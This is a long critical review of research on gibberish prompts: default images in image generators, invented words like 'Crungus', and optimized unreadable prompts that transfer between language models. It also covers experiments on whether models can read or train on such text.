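Image models can produce similar pictures even for unrelated prompts. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) wrote 130 prompts that the commercial generator Midjourney had probably not learned to associate with particular images, including invented names, scrambled words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Midjourney produced four images for each prompt, and two of the researchers sorted all 520 by eye. They found ten pictures that kept recurring for unrelated prompts. One of them, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

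They then looked for the same pattern in 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made from 189,432 short prompts. A program grouped images that looked alike and discarded groups whose prompts shared a word or a topic. It found 4,715 groups of candidate default images, which together made up just under 5% of the collection. Because the prompts were all short, we can't use this figure to estimate the share in Midjourney's output in general.

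Default images suggest another explanation for some apparent hidden words. If a generator tends to draw birds for unfamiliar prompts, many gibberish strings will seem to mean "bird". Birds were among the main motifs in Midjourney's default images. DALL-E 2 is a different model, and its bird string may well have been special, but testing that required counting the birds produced by many other meaningless strings, and Daras and Dimakis gave no such count.

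Two smaller experiments by Simonen and colleagues are relevant to the dispute with Hilton. When they added a style such as cubism to "kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, the style changed but the default motif remained. This weakens Daras and Dimakis's style test, because it shows that a motif can persist across styles even when the model has not linked the word to its meaning. When Simonen and colleagues put unknown words into longer prompts, the words that Midjourney recognized determined the picture. Something similar may have happened when Hilton added "3D render" to the bug string.

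The default images in the first study were partly an effect of the setup. Midjourney started from the same random noise for every prompt, and different noise produced different defaults that shared only some motifs. None of the ten pictures appeared in the larger collection. Simonen and colleagues also found that random strings of characters often triggered default images, but they left these strings out of the main analysis because they wanted prompts that someone might realistically use, so the study doesn't report how often pure gibberish produces default images.

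### Crungus and words built from sounds

In 2022 the comedian Guy Kelly found that Craiyon, formerly DALL-E mini, consistently produced pictures of a hairy, monstrous humanoid when given the invented word "Crungus". This does not look like a default image, since the creature seemed specific to that word.

In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) attributes the effect to phonesthemes, clusters of sounds that recur in words with related meanings. "Crungus" starts like "crash" and "crush", shares its middle with "fungus" and "dungeon", and ends like the Latin name of a species. To test the idea, Fraser combined ten such openings, ten middles and eight endings into 200 invented words and compared them with random strings. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 images for each word or string, 5,664 in all.

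Fraser used CLIP to find each picture's closest match in the whole collection, then measured each word's purity, the share of its pictures whose closest match came from the same word. A word that always produced the same distinctive creature would score 1.

| Group | Number | Mean purity | Median purity | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words built from phonesthemes | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 7 |
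| Random pronounceable strings | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 | 2 |
| Unpronounceable consonant strings | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Crungus, goblin, fungus, mushroom | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 1 (mushroom) |

The difference between the first two groups is about half a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). This is much better evidence than a single striking word, because Fraser decided in advance how to construct the words and reported all the scores. However, perfect scores were similarly rare in both groups, at 3.5% and 2%.

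It is less clear that sounds are responsible. CLIP receives letters, not sounds, and Fraser's recipe often produces complete English words. Joining "sk-" to "-unk-" gives "skunk", and other combinations give "sloth", "broth" and "sludge". A dictionary check removed candidates that were English words, but an English word with an ending attached could pass. The phonestheme words were also longer, at five to nine letters, while the random pronounceable strings had at most five. A fair comparison would match the two groups for length and exclude any candidate containing a real word.

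Fraser set aside four of the seven words with perfect scores because they had an obvious source. For example, "skogum" gave forests and contains the Swedish word for forest, and "crashor" contains the English word "crash". The three that Fraser kept as genuinely new were "snudgeoid" (robots), "crashax" (dune buggies) and "broomix" (a cartoon character in the style of *Asterix*). But "crashax" also contains "crash", "broomix" contains "broom", and "snudgeoid" ends like "android" and "humanoid". Fraser calls "-ix" arguably the strongest phonestheme in the set, yet words with that ending had the lowest average purity of all eight endings.

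Other work on sound symbolism in CLIP has produced conflicting results. People reliably match the invented word "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with jagged ones. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) found strong signs of the same association in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They compared the vectors of invented words, and of pictures generated from those words, with the vectors of adjectives such as "sharp". In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) used a stricter test modeled on the human experiments, in which CLIP had to pick a fitting label for both the round and the jagged picture in a pair. Two versions of CLIP succeeded about 80% of the time with real adjectives, but neither succeeded consistently with invented words.

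Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the earlier method detected spelling patterns specific to one language. Iida and Funakura repeated it with Japanese models and did not find the expected effect, although Japanese speakers show a very strong one. If that suspicion is right, models draw invented words based on the real words they resemble, and sound matters only because words that sound alike tend to be spelled alike.

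### Hand-picked strings and base rates

A single well-documented string is enough to show that a gibberish prompt can reliably produce a subject, and even Hilton accepted this for the bird string. Determining whether such strings belong to a vocabulary requires examining many of them, and hand-picked cases are badly suited to that.

Fraser's control groups give a rough idea of how easily a consistent string can turn up by accident. Three of the 150 random strings had perfect purity, or 2%. At that rate, someone who tries 50 random strings has a 64% chance of finding at least one:

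$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The rate for DALL-E 2 may have been different. Daras and Dimakis did not say how many strings they tried, but they did say that good ones were hard to find. Millière also observed that most of DALL-E 2's garbled text had no reliable association with a subject. Choosing the strings that work is a search done by hand, and like an automatic search, it selects strings for their effect.

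Two of the three accidental successes also referred to something real. "Gopis" are the milkmaids devoted to Krishna in Hindu tradition, and "coxen" occurs in the name of an Australian parrot. Fraser could explain the third, "wtxmtb", only as a probable quirk of the tokenizer. A random string can match a real word that the experimenter does not know, so it is risky to infer a private code just because a string looks like nonsense.

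Another problem is that people judging pictures by eye may find what they are looking for. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people a picture with a prompt that mentioned a black raven on a woman's head, but they had generated the picture with the meaningless word "Greagoft" in place of "raven". Viewers gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for another picture that came from exactly the prompt shown. The change in the picture was subtle, and viewers were much less satisfied when a substitution was more noticeable. A fair test of gibberish would have people label the pictures without seeing the prompts or knowing the hypothesis.

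### Repeating the experiment

Later attempts to repeat the original finding are scarce. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a short blog post from the database company Weaviate, describes a success with the newer DALL-E 3. The writer used the prompt about two farmers and vegetables, copied "cagama gur gerano" from the result, used it as a prompt, and got a fantasy creature. The post gives no count of failures and has no control strings. The writer also interprets the result as generously as the original paper did, concluding that the farmers, who were supposed to be discussing vegetables, were discussing fantasy creatures.

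Newer generators make the experiment harder to interpret. A model that spells correctly produces little garbled text to copy. Simonen and colleagues mention that some commercial systems also rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it, so consistent images might reflect how the rewriting program interpreted the string.

Researchers can no longer test DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* said that DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 would shut down on May 12, 2026, and Notebookcheck confirms that the company removed both that day. Open models such as Stable Diffusion would allow a fuller test, because anyone can measure how close their text encoder places a string to "bird" and then change one token at a time. But the test would need new strings, since those that Daras and Dimakis copied from DALL-E 2 may have no effect on another model.

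## Natural prompts paired with gibberish equivalents

Melamed and colleagues studied gibberish prompts that had known readable counterparts, unlike the strings copied from DALL-E 2's pictures. They took 100 requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training assistants, and searched for a gibberish equivalent of each using the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. They released a first version of the paper in 2023 and published it at a language-processing conference in 2024.

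### Recovering a prompt from its replies

The search looks for the prompt that makes 100 sampled replies to the original as probable as possible. To see why this lowers the KL divergence, call the original $p^*$ and the candidate $p$. The divergence is the expected gap in log-probability over replies to the original:

$$D(p^* \| p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

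Averaging over the 100 sampled replies $d_1, \dots, d_{100}$ gives an estimate:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p^*) \;-\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log P(d_i \mid p)$$

Only the second sum depends on $p$, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the candidate with the lowest estimated divergence gives the whole set of replies the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation, with the replies as the data and the prompt as the unknown quantity.

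Because the probabilities multiply, a candidate prompt can score badly if it makes just one reply very improbable. Suppose two sampled replies have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 under the original prompt. Under candidate A, each has a probability of 0.01, for an estimated divergence of about 1.2. Candidate B nearly matches the original on the second reply, at 0.04, but the first has a probability of only 0.0001, so B's estimated divergence is worse, at about 2.8.

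One reason Melamed and colleagues give for using KL divergence is that it limits how much the probability of any set of replies can differ between two prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, the difference is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the divergence. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below 2. The star-formation string's score of 4.4 gives a bound of about 1.5, which guarantees nothing. The claim in the paper's abstract that its gibberish prompts "provably elicit similar behavior" is too strong for many of them.

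### A paraphrase can score worse than gibberish

The full results include several other substitutes for "Describe the star formation process." The last column, calculated assuming natural logarithms, shows how many times less probable a typical reply to the original prompt becomes when the model is given the substitute instead.

| Substitute | Source | Divergence | Times less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
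| What is the star formation process? | GPT-4 | 0.7 | 2 |
| D CreensiveSeqarfuce describing star* formed monde | Search with a fluency penalty | 3.5 | 33 |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | Search from a readable start | 4.4 | 80 |
| stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | Search from arbitrary tokens | 5.3 | 200 |
| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | GPT-4 | 13.2 | 540,000 |
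| What leads to the creation of new stars? | GPT-4 | 16.3 | 12 million |

The fifth substitute only slightly rewords the original request, yet it scores far worse than any of the gibberish. This is probably because Vicuna's replies repeat wording from the request, so "star formation process" and "process by which a star is formed" lead to different opening sentences. Small differences also add up over a long reply. In a 200-token reply, a divergence of 16.3 means each token is only about 8% less probable on average, and a divergence of 4.4 means about 2%. A reader might not notice any difference in the quality of the explanation.

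The paper's prominent contrast between 4.4 and 16.3 also depends on chance. Melamed and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five prompts that could have produced the replies and picked one at random. In another run they drew "What is the star formation process?", which scored better than every gibberish string in the table. So gibberish can match a model's output better than some good paraphrases, but the results don't show that it can do better than the best readable prompt.

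A trivial rewording of a prompt can be a worse substitute for it than gibberish. "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." scored 4.7 as a substitute for "Calculate 7 times 5.", slightly worse than the star-formation string scored as a substitute for the prompt it was meant to replace.

The opposite error also occurs, since a substitute can omit part of the request and still score well. One original prompt asked for the surface area of a cube with a side of 5 cm. A gibberish substitute scored 3.0, although its readable parts, "computer How", "total surface" and "cube three", don't include the 5. The readable question "What is the calculation for determining the total surface area of a cube?" also omits the 5, and scored 5.3. Omitting a detail adds little to the score if the model might supply that detail by itself. If Vicuna chose 5 cm as its example one time in ten, leaving out the number would add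 only ln 10, or 2.3.

A low divergence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two prompts to mean the same thing. Requests with the same meaning can produce differently worded replies, and different requests can produce the same reply, as "What is 7 times 5?" and "What is 30 plus 5?" might. Researchers who try to reconstruct prompts face this ambiguity. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) notes that different inputs can generate the same output with high probability. *PTP* (2026) describes a model trained to work backwards from a response to a prompt, which can return several plausible prompts for one response.

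### Where the search starts

A search that started from arbitrary tokens did about as well as GPT-4's suggestions, getting closer to the original in 54% of comparisons. A search that started from one of those suggestions got closer than the suggestions in 92% of comparisons and closer than the search from arbitrary tokens in 90%.

The strings that started from arbitrary tokens are better evidence about what a model responds to, because no word in them can be left over from a readable draft. They still contain real words, often in several languages. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search found a string that scored 7.5 and contained "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and "использова" (the stem of a Russian word for "used"). For "Calculate 7 times 5.", it found a string with "Seven", "times" and "fünf" (German for "five").

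The search could use any token, yet it repeatedly produced recognizable words for the parts of the request, as the degraded-text reading predicts. A private vocabulary could still explain the rest of each string, but the results give no independent reason to think so, because the most obvious components already have ordinary meanings.

Some searches failed, including those for an Alpaca prompt that is just the statement "I started eating healthier." The ordinary search scored 23.9 from a readable start and 23.8 from arbitrary tokens, and the best of the other variants scored 17.7 (lower is better).

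### Attempts to make the strings readable

Melamed and colleagues tried two ways to make the results more readable. One was to penalize strings to which Vicuna assigns low probability, which made the strings more fluent, though many were still garbled. When both searches started from readable text, the penalized search beat the ordinary one in only 30% of comparisons.

The second was to remove about 15,000 tokens that did not appear in a body of English text, which got rid of most foreign letters and special characters. The restricted search won 56% of comparisons with the ordinary one, which is not a statistically significant difference. The search evidently did not need the foreign letters, even if they were words in a private code. Replacing them with English fragments such as "enk" and "andal" did not make the strings easier to understand.

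At least one good readable equivalent always exists, since the original prompt has a divergence of zero. The searches failed to find it, so neither result shows that such equivalents are rare or missing. Nando Tezoh and colleagues have since recovered readable prompts by sampling with a prior.

### Shuffling and replacing tokens

If a gibberish prompt is a loose collection of keywords, shuffling its tokens should not matter much. Melamed and colleagues shuffled each original and its gibberish equivalent many times and recorded which of the two changed the model's replies more. The answer depended on the model:

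- **Pythia**, a family of base models: the original was more sensitive to order in every pair, at all seven sizes they tested.
- **Phi-2 and Gemma-2B**: the original was more sensitive in 97% and 84% of pairs, when the search had a readable start.
- **Vicuna**: the original was more sensitive in 52% of pairs when the search started from arbitrary tokens and 39% when it had a readable start.
- **Mistral-7B**: the original was more sensitive in only 25% of pairs.

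The Pythia result fits the keyword idea, but it could also arise because the Pythia strings matched their originals poorly to begin with, and shuffling can't much reduce an effect that is already weak. The Mistral result suggests that neighboring tokens in its strings affect the model in combination. They might follow a grammar, as the message reading implies, or they might just spell out damaged words that shuffling breaks up. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures how much the replies change, not whether the shuffled string forms a different, coherent request.

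In a second test, Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with the placeholder a model uses for unknown text. Replacing a token generally changed the replies more for a gibberish prompt than for its original. Very few tokens in the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 strings had no effect, although Melamed and colleagues had thought that a few keywords might drive the output while the other tokens did nothing.

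This is the best evidence in the paper against a simple keyword account, since fragments like "bundcules" apparently have an effect. But a fragment can have an effect without having content. Ordinary sentences contain redundancy. For example, "Describe the star formation process" would lose little without "the". A search over a fixed number of slots fills each one with whatever improves the score, so it tends to leave less redundancy. The conditioning reading predicts the same result.

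The placeholder is also an unusual token that might disrupt a model by itself. Rakotonirina and colleagues later tried thousands of replacements and found that some tokens are fillers that many unrelated tokens can replace. Melamed and colleagues deleted tokens instead in their 2025 paper and found that a single token usually accounted for most of the effect.

### Transfer to other models

Melamed and colleagues were most surprised that their strings also worked on other models. They gave 100 strings from Vicuna, all found by searches that started from readable text, to a range of open and commercial models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 (does not answer the original request at all) to 3 (answers it faithfully).

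| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 71 | 24 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Gemini Pro got slightly more top ratings than Vicuna, the model the strings came from. This would be very strange if the strings were in a code private to Vicuna. Gemini Pro may write better answers once it has identified the topic, but it also failed completely more often than Vicuna. All the commercial models in the table got few middling ratings, possibly because they tend to either answer a strange request properly or ask what the user meant. If so, some of Claude 3 Haiku's 59 failures could reflect caution rather than an inability to identify the topic.

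Melamed and colleagues also tested transfer between models of different sizes, using Pythia models that had learned from the same text in the same order. These searches started from arbitrary tokens, and the originals were 100 everyday sentences. The table gives average divergences for three of the seven sizes, where M stands for millions of parameters and B for billions:

| Search ran on | Tested on 70M | Tested on 1B | Tested on 6.9B |
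|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 13.3 | 26.8 | 28.5 |
| 1B | 17.0 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| 6.9B | 18.0 | 22.7 | 19.7 |

They concluded that strings from large models transfer very well to small ones and that strings from small models transfer worse to large ones, but most of this asymmetry disappears when strings are compared on the same model. On the 6.9B model, strings from the 70M model score 44% worse than the model's own, and on the 70M model, strings from the 6.9B model score 35% worse than its own. This comparison is fairer than their measure, which divides a string's divergence on the new model by its divergence on the model it came from. Small models tend to have lower divergences whatever string they get, so that measure makes transfer to them look good.

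*RLPrompt* (2022) found the reverse pattern using a different search method and measuring task performance. Its prompts, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", worked as well or better on larger models and much worse on smaller ones. Larger models usually do better at a task whatever the prompt, so the choice of measure may also partly explain this pattern. Neither result establishes that a shared code carries over better in one direction between small and large models.

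### Why the strings transfer

The best argument in this work for reading the strings as messages is that they transfer between models. A quirk of Vicuna's network should not affect Gemini Pro, so the strings must contain something that both models can use. In *Prompts to Large Language Models Have Evil Twins* (2025), a news release from the university where most of the team worked, GW Engineering says transfer suggests "some higher level shared representation of prompts across different models".

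That may well be true, but it is also true of English. The string for "Name two ways to aerate soil." is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". Any competent model could guess the request from these words, and so could a person who looked up "két". In the complete results, a few searches also left their readable starting text unchanged, such as "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." If the transfer test used the same 100 strings, as it appears to, some of its successes involved no gibberish.

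Melamed and colleagues did not run an obvious control, which was to remove the unreadable pieces from each string and test the remaining words on the same models. If "aerate soil két ways" got the same ratings as the full string, the unreadable pieces would have contributed nothing to transfer.

An earlier study gives the keyword explanation some support. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) searched for five-token prompts that make a model complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. Prompts found on BERT gave 50.1% accuracy on BERT itself and 47.0% on a larger BERT. On T5-large, a different kind of model, they gave 32.3%, compared with 42.0% for T5-large's own prompts. The researchers then used BERT to propose tokens and T5-large to choose among them. These prompts had the best average accuracy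 across 15 models, and 86% of their tokens were real English words, compared with 82% for BERT alone and 72% for T5-large alone. The difference from BERT is small, but in the direction the degraded-text reading predicts.

A second explanation is shared training data, which could give different models the same faint associations with a fragment like "efect". But the Pythia models had identical training data, and strings still worked considerably worse on a model of another size. Part of each string's effect must therefore depend on the individual network.

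The two explanations may apply to different parts of a string. Keywords could convey the request, which is all that GPT-4's ratings measure, while the other fragments could adjust the exact wording of one model's replies, which KL divergence measures. That would explain why replacing a fragment can matter on Vicuna even though the string still works on Gemini Pro. If so, removing the unreadable fragments should raise the divergence on Vicuna and barely change the ratings on other models.

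Transfer is also common among optimized prompts in general. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested optimized guidance for solving chess puzzles and found that Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two other models improved significantly with prompts optimized for different models. This transfer can be explained without a private code. Duan and colleagues partly built transfer into their strings by choosing the candidates that scored best across several models.

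### Newer models

All the models in the original transfer test date from 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Melamed and colleagues repeated the search, but not the transfer test, on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, most of them from the newer Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families. They tried 1,200 prompts per model and kept the strings with a divergence of 10 or less. The number kept ranged from 532 for base Qwen2.5-1.5B to 1,156 for base Gemma 2 2B.

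Gibberish equivalents are therefore not peculiar to Vicuna, although the threshold is loose. At a divergence of 10, a typical reply is about 22,000 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original prompt. Gibberish equivalents don't depend on assistant training either, since base models also respond to them. Neither kind of model was consistently easier to match. More strings passed for the assistant version of Qwen2.5-1.5B than for its base version (1,079 against 532), but with Llama 3.2 1B more passed for the base version (891 against 765).

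The evidence is thinner for larger and more recent models. GW Engineering shows one pair of prompts that get the same response from ChatGPT-4o. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) treats gibberish prompts as a weakness and proposes a training method to make models more robust to them.

*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a transfer test on current models. Models compressed passages into a dense mixture of abbreviations, symbols and words from several languages, then answered questions about the passages using only compressed text, either their own or another model's. DeepSeek answered 94.4% of 214 questions correctly with the original passages, 90.2% with text compressed by GPT-5.4, 78.5% with its own compressed text and 69.6% with Kimi's. GPT-5.4 compressed least, which may be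 why DeepSeek did better with GPT-5.4's text than with its own.

Zhu and colleagues show that current models can read each other's compressed text even when people find it very hard to read, and suggest that this is because the models' training overlaps. But a model wrote that text on request, using words and symbols with established meanings, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether strings from a token-by-token search would transfer between models as well today as they did in 2024.

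## Whether models can answer questions about gibberish text

A gibberish prompt could produce a good explanation of star formation by conveying only the topic. Duan and colleagues set a harder test, in which a model read a gibberish version of a short passage and then answered questions in ordinary English about the passage's details. Their study is the best experimental evidence that gibberish can have content.

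### Searching for strings that models can translate

Melamed and colleagues scored a string by how probable it made the replies to the original prompt. Duan and colleagues scored it by how probable it made the original text itself, when a model received the string with an instruction such as to translate it into natural language. For an original text $S$, they looked for the string

$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t),$$

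where $M$ runs over the models in the search and $t$ over the instructions. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. Because the formula adds logarithms, a string that fails badly on either model gets a poor score.

The search starts from the original words in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them. It then swaps single tokens, much as GCG does, and keeps the swap with the best combined score.

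One original sentence was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." Its gibberish version begins and ends with fragments of computer code, and the middle reads "stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch". "Gold-Mine" appears near the end. A patient reader could work out that something involving 20% happened to GoldMine's stock price last week, but would have to guess whether the price rose or fell because the word "increased" is missing.

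To check the finished strings, Duan and colleagues had them translated back into ordinary language. The translation matched the original exactly for 56% of the passages in their first test and 66% in their second, so many strings didn't translate back perfectly even though the search had optimized them for that task.

### Invented facts and arithmetic stories

For the first test, GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 short statements about nonexistent companies and people, and the researchers kept 100 varied ones. One statement was that EcoGardens had launched a new sustainable packaging initiative. The questions about it were which company had launched the initiative and what EcoGardens had launched. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right keywords.

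The second test used 100 of the easier problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The test turned each problem's story into gibberish but left the question in English.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original passages, the shuffled words with exclamation marks, and the finished gibberish. The search used only the first two models.

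| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: gibberish | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
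| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| **Average of the last five** | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

On models that played no part in the search, gibberish preserved about 82% of the original accuracy on facts and 62% on arithmetic. *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), a feature article from the lead institution, NUS Computing, mistakenly gives the 62% as the models' accuracy, which was 54%. The results were similar when Duan and colleagues presented the gibberish in one turn of a conversation and asked the question in the next, averaging 86% on facts and 51% on arithmetic.

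If a string contains only one company name, a model can answer the factual question of which company launched the initiative without interpreting the rest of the string. Duan and colleagues added the arithmetic problems for this reason. To find the total number of arms in Carly's collection, a model has to recover three numbers and how they relate. The right answer is 7 × 5 + 14 = 49, but 7 × 14 + 5 = 103 uses the same numbers. The gibberish version contains "7", "5", "14", "starfish" and "seastar", all out of order. Background information that starfish usually have five arms would help a model choose the right calculation.

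Memory probably doesn't fully explain these results. The models may also have seen these public problems and their answers during training, but they did only half as well on the shuffled stories, which contain the same names and numbers and so should trigger the same memories.

Mistral and Vicuna, the two models used in the search, beat the similarly sized Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 30 points on factual questions. They had no advantage on arithmetic, where Llama-3-70B did best and kept three quarters of its original score, while Vicuna kept less than a third. The strings are partly tailored to the models used to select them, but a more capable model can make better use of them even if it wasn't used in the search. This result is expected if the strings are degraded text, but would be strange if they were a private code shared by Mistral and Vicuna.

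### Models without assistant training

Duan and colleagues also gave the arithmetic test to two base models. They put worked examples in ordinary English before each problem to show the models the answer format. With eight examples, Mistral-7B answered 38% of the gibberish problems and 71% of the originals, and Llama-3-8B answered 42% and 87%. With one example, the scores on gibberish fell to 23% for Mistral-7B and 33% for Llama-3-8B.

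So a model can extract information from these strings without assistant training. The eight examples may have mattered because a base model tends to continue a text in the same style, so it tends to follow gibberish with more gibberish. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found a similar difference between reading and replying when it split ordinary text into tokens in ways that models had not seen in training. Base models and assistants both understood the text, but only the assistants could continue it fluently.

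### Why gibberish beats shuffled words

The most puzzling result in the study is that average accuracy on arithmetic was twice as high with the gibberish passages as with shuffled ones. A shuffled passage contains every word of the original, whereas the search replaced some of those words with apparent junk. If models merely picked out keywords, the shuffled passages should have been at least as easy.

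One possible explanation is that the search restored useful word order. The readable pieces of the EcoGardens string are, in order, "EcoGardens", "sust", "able", "nouvelles" (French for "new"), "packstoff" (close to a German word for packaging material), "launched" and "initiative". Only "launched" is far from its original place, and foreign equivalents replace two of the English words. But the Carly string is still badly scrambled, so word order can't be the whole explanation.

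Selection may explain some of the rest. The search tried many variants and kept those that two models could translate, whereas each shuffled passage was a single random arrangement. A fairer comparison would shuffle the original words thousands of times, without adding junk, and keep the arrangement that the models translate best. If that arrangement did as well as the gibberish, there would be no effect of the junk to explain.

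Duan and colleagues compared gibberish with shortened arithmetic stories, which kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens and sometimes had random tokens inserted. Even with 70% of the tokens, Llama-3-70B answered only 24% of the problems, against 75% with gibberish. They take this as a sign that gibberish preserves a latent structure that models need for reasoning. But their example of a shortened Carly story is missing the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem, while the gibberish version kept all three numbers.

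### Training on gibberish

In the second half of the study, Duan and colleagues tested whether models can learn from gibberish. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions and answers for training assistants, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions so that the search could handle them. They then trained three base models on four versions of the set. The answers were always in ordinary language, while the instructions were natural, gibberish, random tokens or missing.

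The models trained on gibberish instructions did about as well as those trained on natural ones, winning between 47% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The table gives average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many existing tests.

| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Gibberish | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
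| Missing | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

A model can score well here without having learned to read gibberish. All the models trained on the same good answers, and Gemma came within 0.023 of its best score with no instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did better after training with missing or random instructions (0.579 and 0.563) than with natural ones (0.545). The large gap for Llama-3-70B is more persuasive. A model trained on random instructions learns that the answer is unrelated to the request, whereas gibberish instructions evidently kept enough of the connection, though surviving keywords would be enough to do that.

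A second training experiment directly tested whether models can read gibberish. Duan and colleagues made gibberish versions of 1,333 GSM8K training problems and paired each with several worked answers, making 14,886 examples. They trained four models on these and tested them on 654 new gibberish problems. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the natural versions, 14.5% with the problems missing and 11.9% with random tokens in their place.

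The gain of 11 points over natural training means that the gibberish strings have something in common that a model can learn and apply to new ones. Duan and colleagues call these "generalizable unnatural patterns", and a shared vocabulary would be one such pattern. Another is that the search scatters similar scraps of code and foreign words through every string, so a model trained on them could get better at ignoring the scraps. Training a model on shuffled stories full of random code would help to distinguish these two explanations, because the model would practice ignoring scraps without learning the shared vocabulary.

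### What happens as a model reads the string

Duan and colleagues propose that a model first extracts keywords, then works out how they fit together as it reads the question. To test the first step, they deleted each token of the arithmetic gibberish in turn and measured how far this moved Llama-3-8B's final internal vector, from which the model predicts the next token. Deleting a token that survived from the original story usually moved the vector further than deleting any of the other tokens. So the model relies mostly on surviving words, although some of the junk also had an effect.

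The evidence for the second step is weaker. As Duan and colleagues fed in more of the question, the model's internal vectors for the gibberish and for the original passage became more alike, especially after the question's relevant words. They infer that the question helps the model organize the keywords. But the same question followed both passages, and identical endings could make the vectors more alike even if the gibberish conveyed nothing to the model. They report no comparison with an unrelated passage followed by the same question, which would have measured this effect.

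They also converted vectors from the middle of the network into words. For a story about Brandon selling geckos, the keywords in the gibberish were "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", and the converted vectors included the sequence "He sold". The model may have been reordering the keywords. But such vectors also reflect a model's guess at the next word, and "sold" is a reasonable guess after "He" in a text about selling.

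The researchers also trained a small program to read grammatical structure from Llama-3-8B's vectors for ordinary English, then applied it to the EcoGardens string. They highlight part of the result, paraphrased as "EcoGardens proceeded initiative that launched one sustainable pack". They consider this close to the original, but the grammar is wrong because the initiative launches a pack, whereas in the original EcoGardens launches the initiative. The example is better evidence that the model extracts keywords than that it reassembles them correctly.

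The arithmetic scores are better evidence for reassembly than any of these measurements, because a model can rarely solve a problem without matching each number to what it describes. *Word Form Matters* (2025) provides independent evidence that models also repair damage within words. Given words with scrambled letters, models recovered the meaning gradually from layer to layer. They relied mainly on the form of the word, whereas people adjust how much they rely on context to how badly the word is damaged.

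### Bugs and features in images

The title *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* alludes to a debate about image classifiers. An adversarial image has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Many researchers regarded such errors as flaws in the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the errors result from patterns that do predict the label.

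Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image $x$. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

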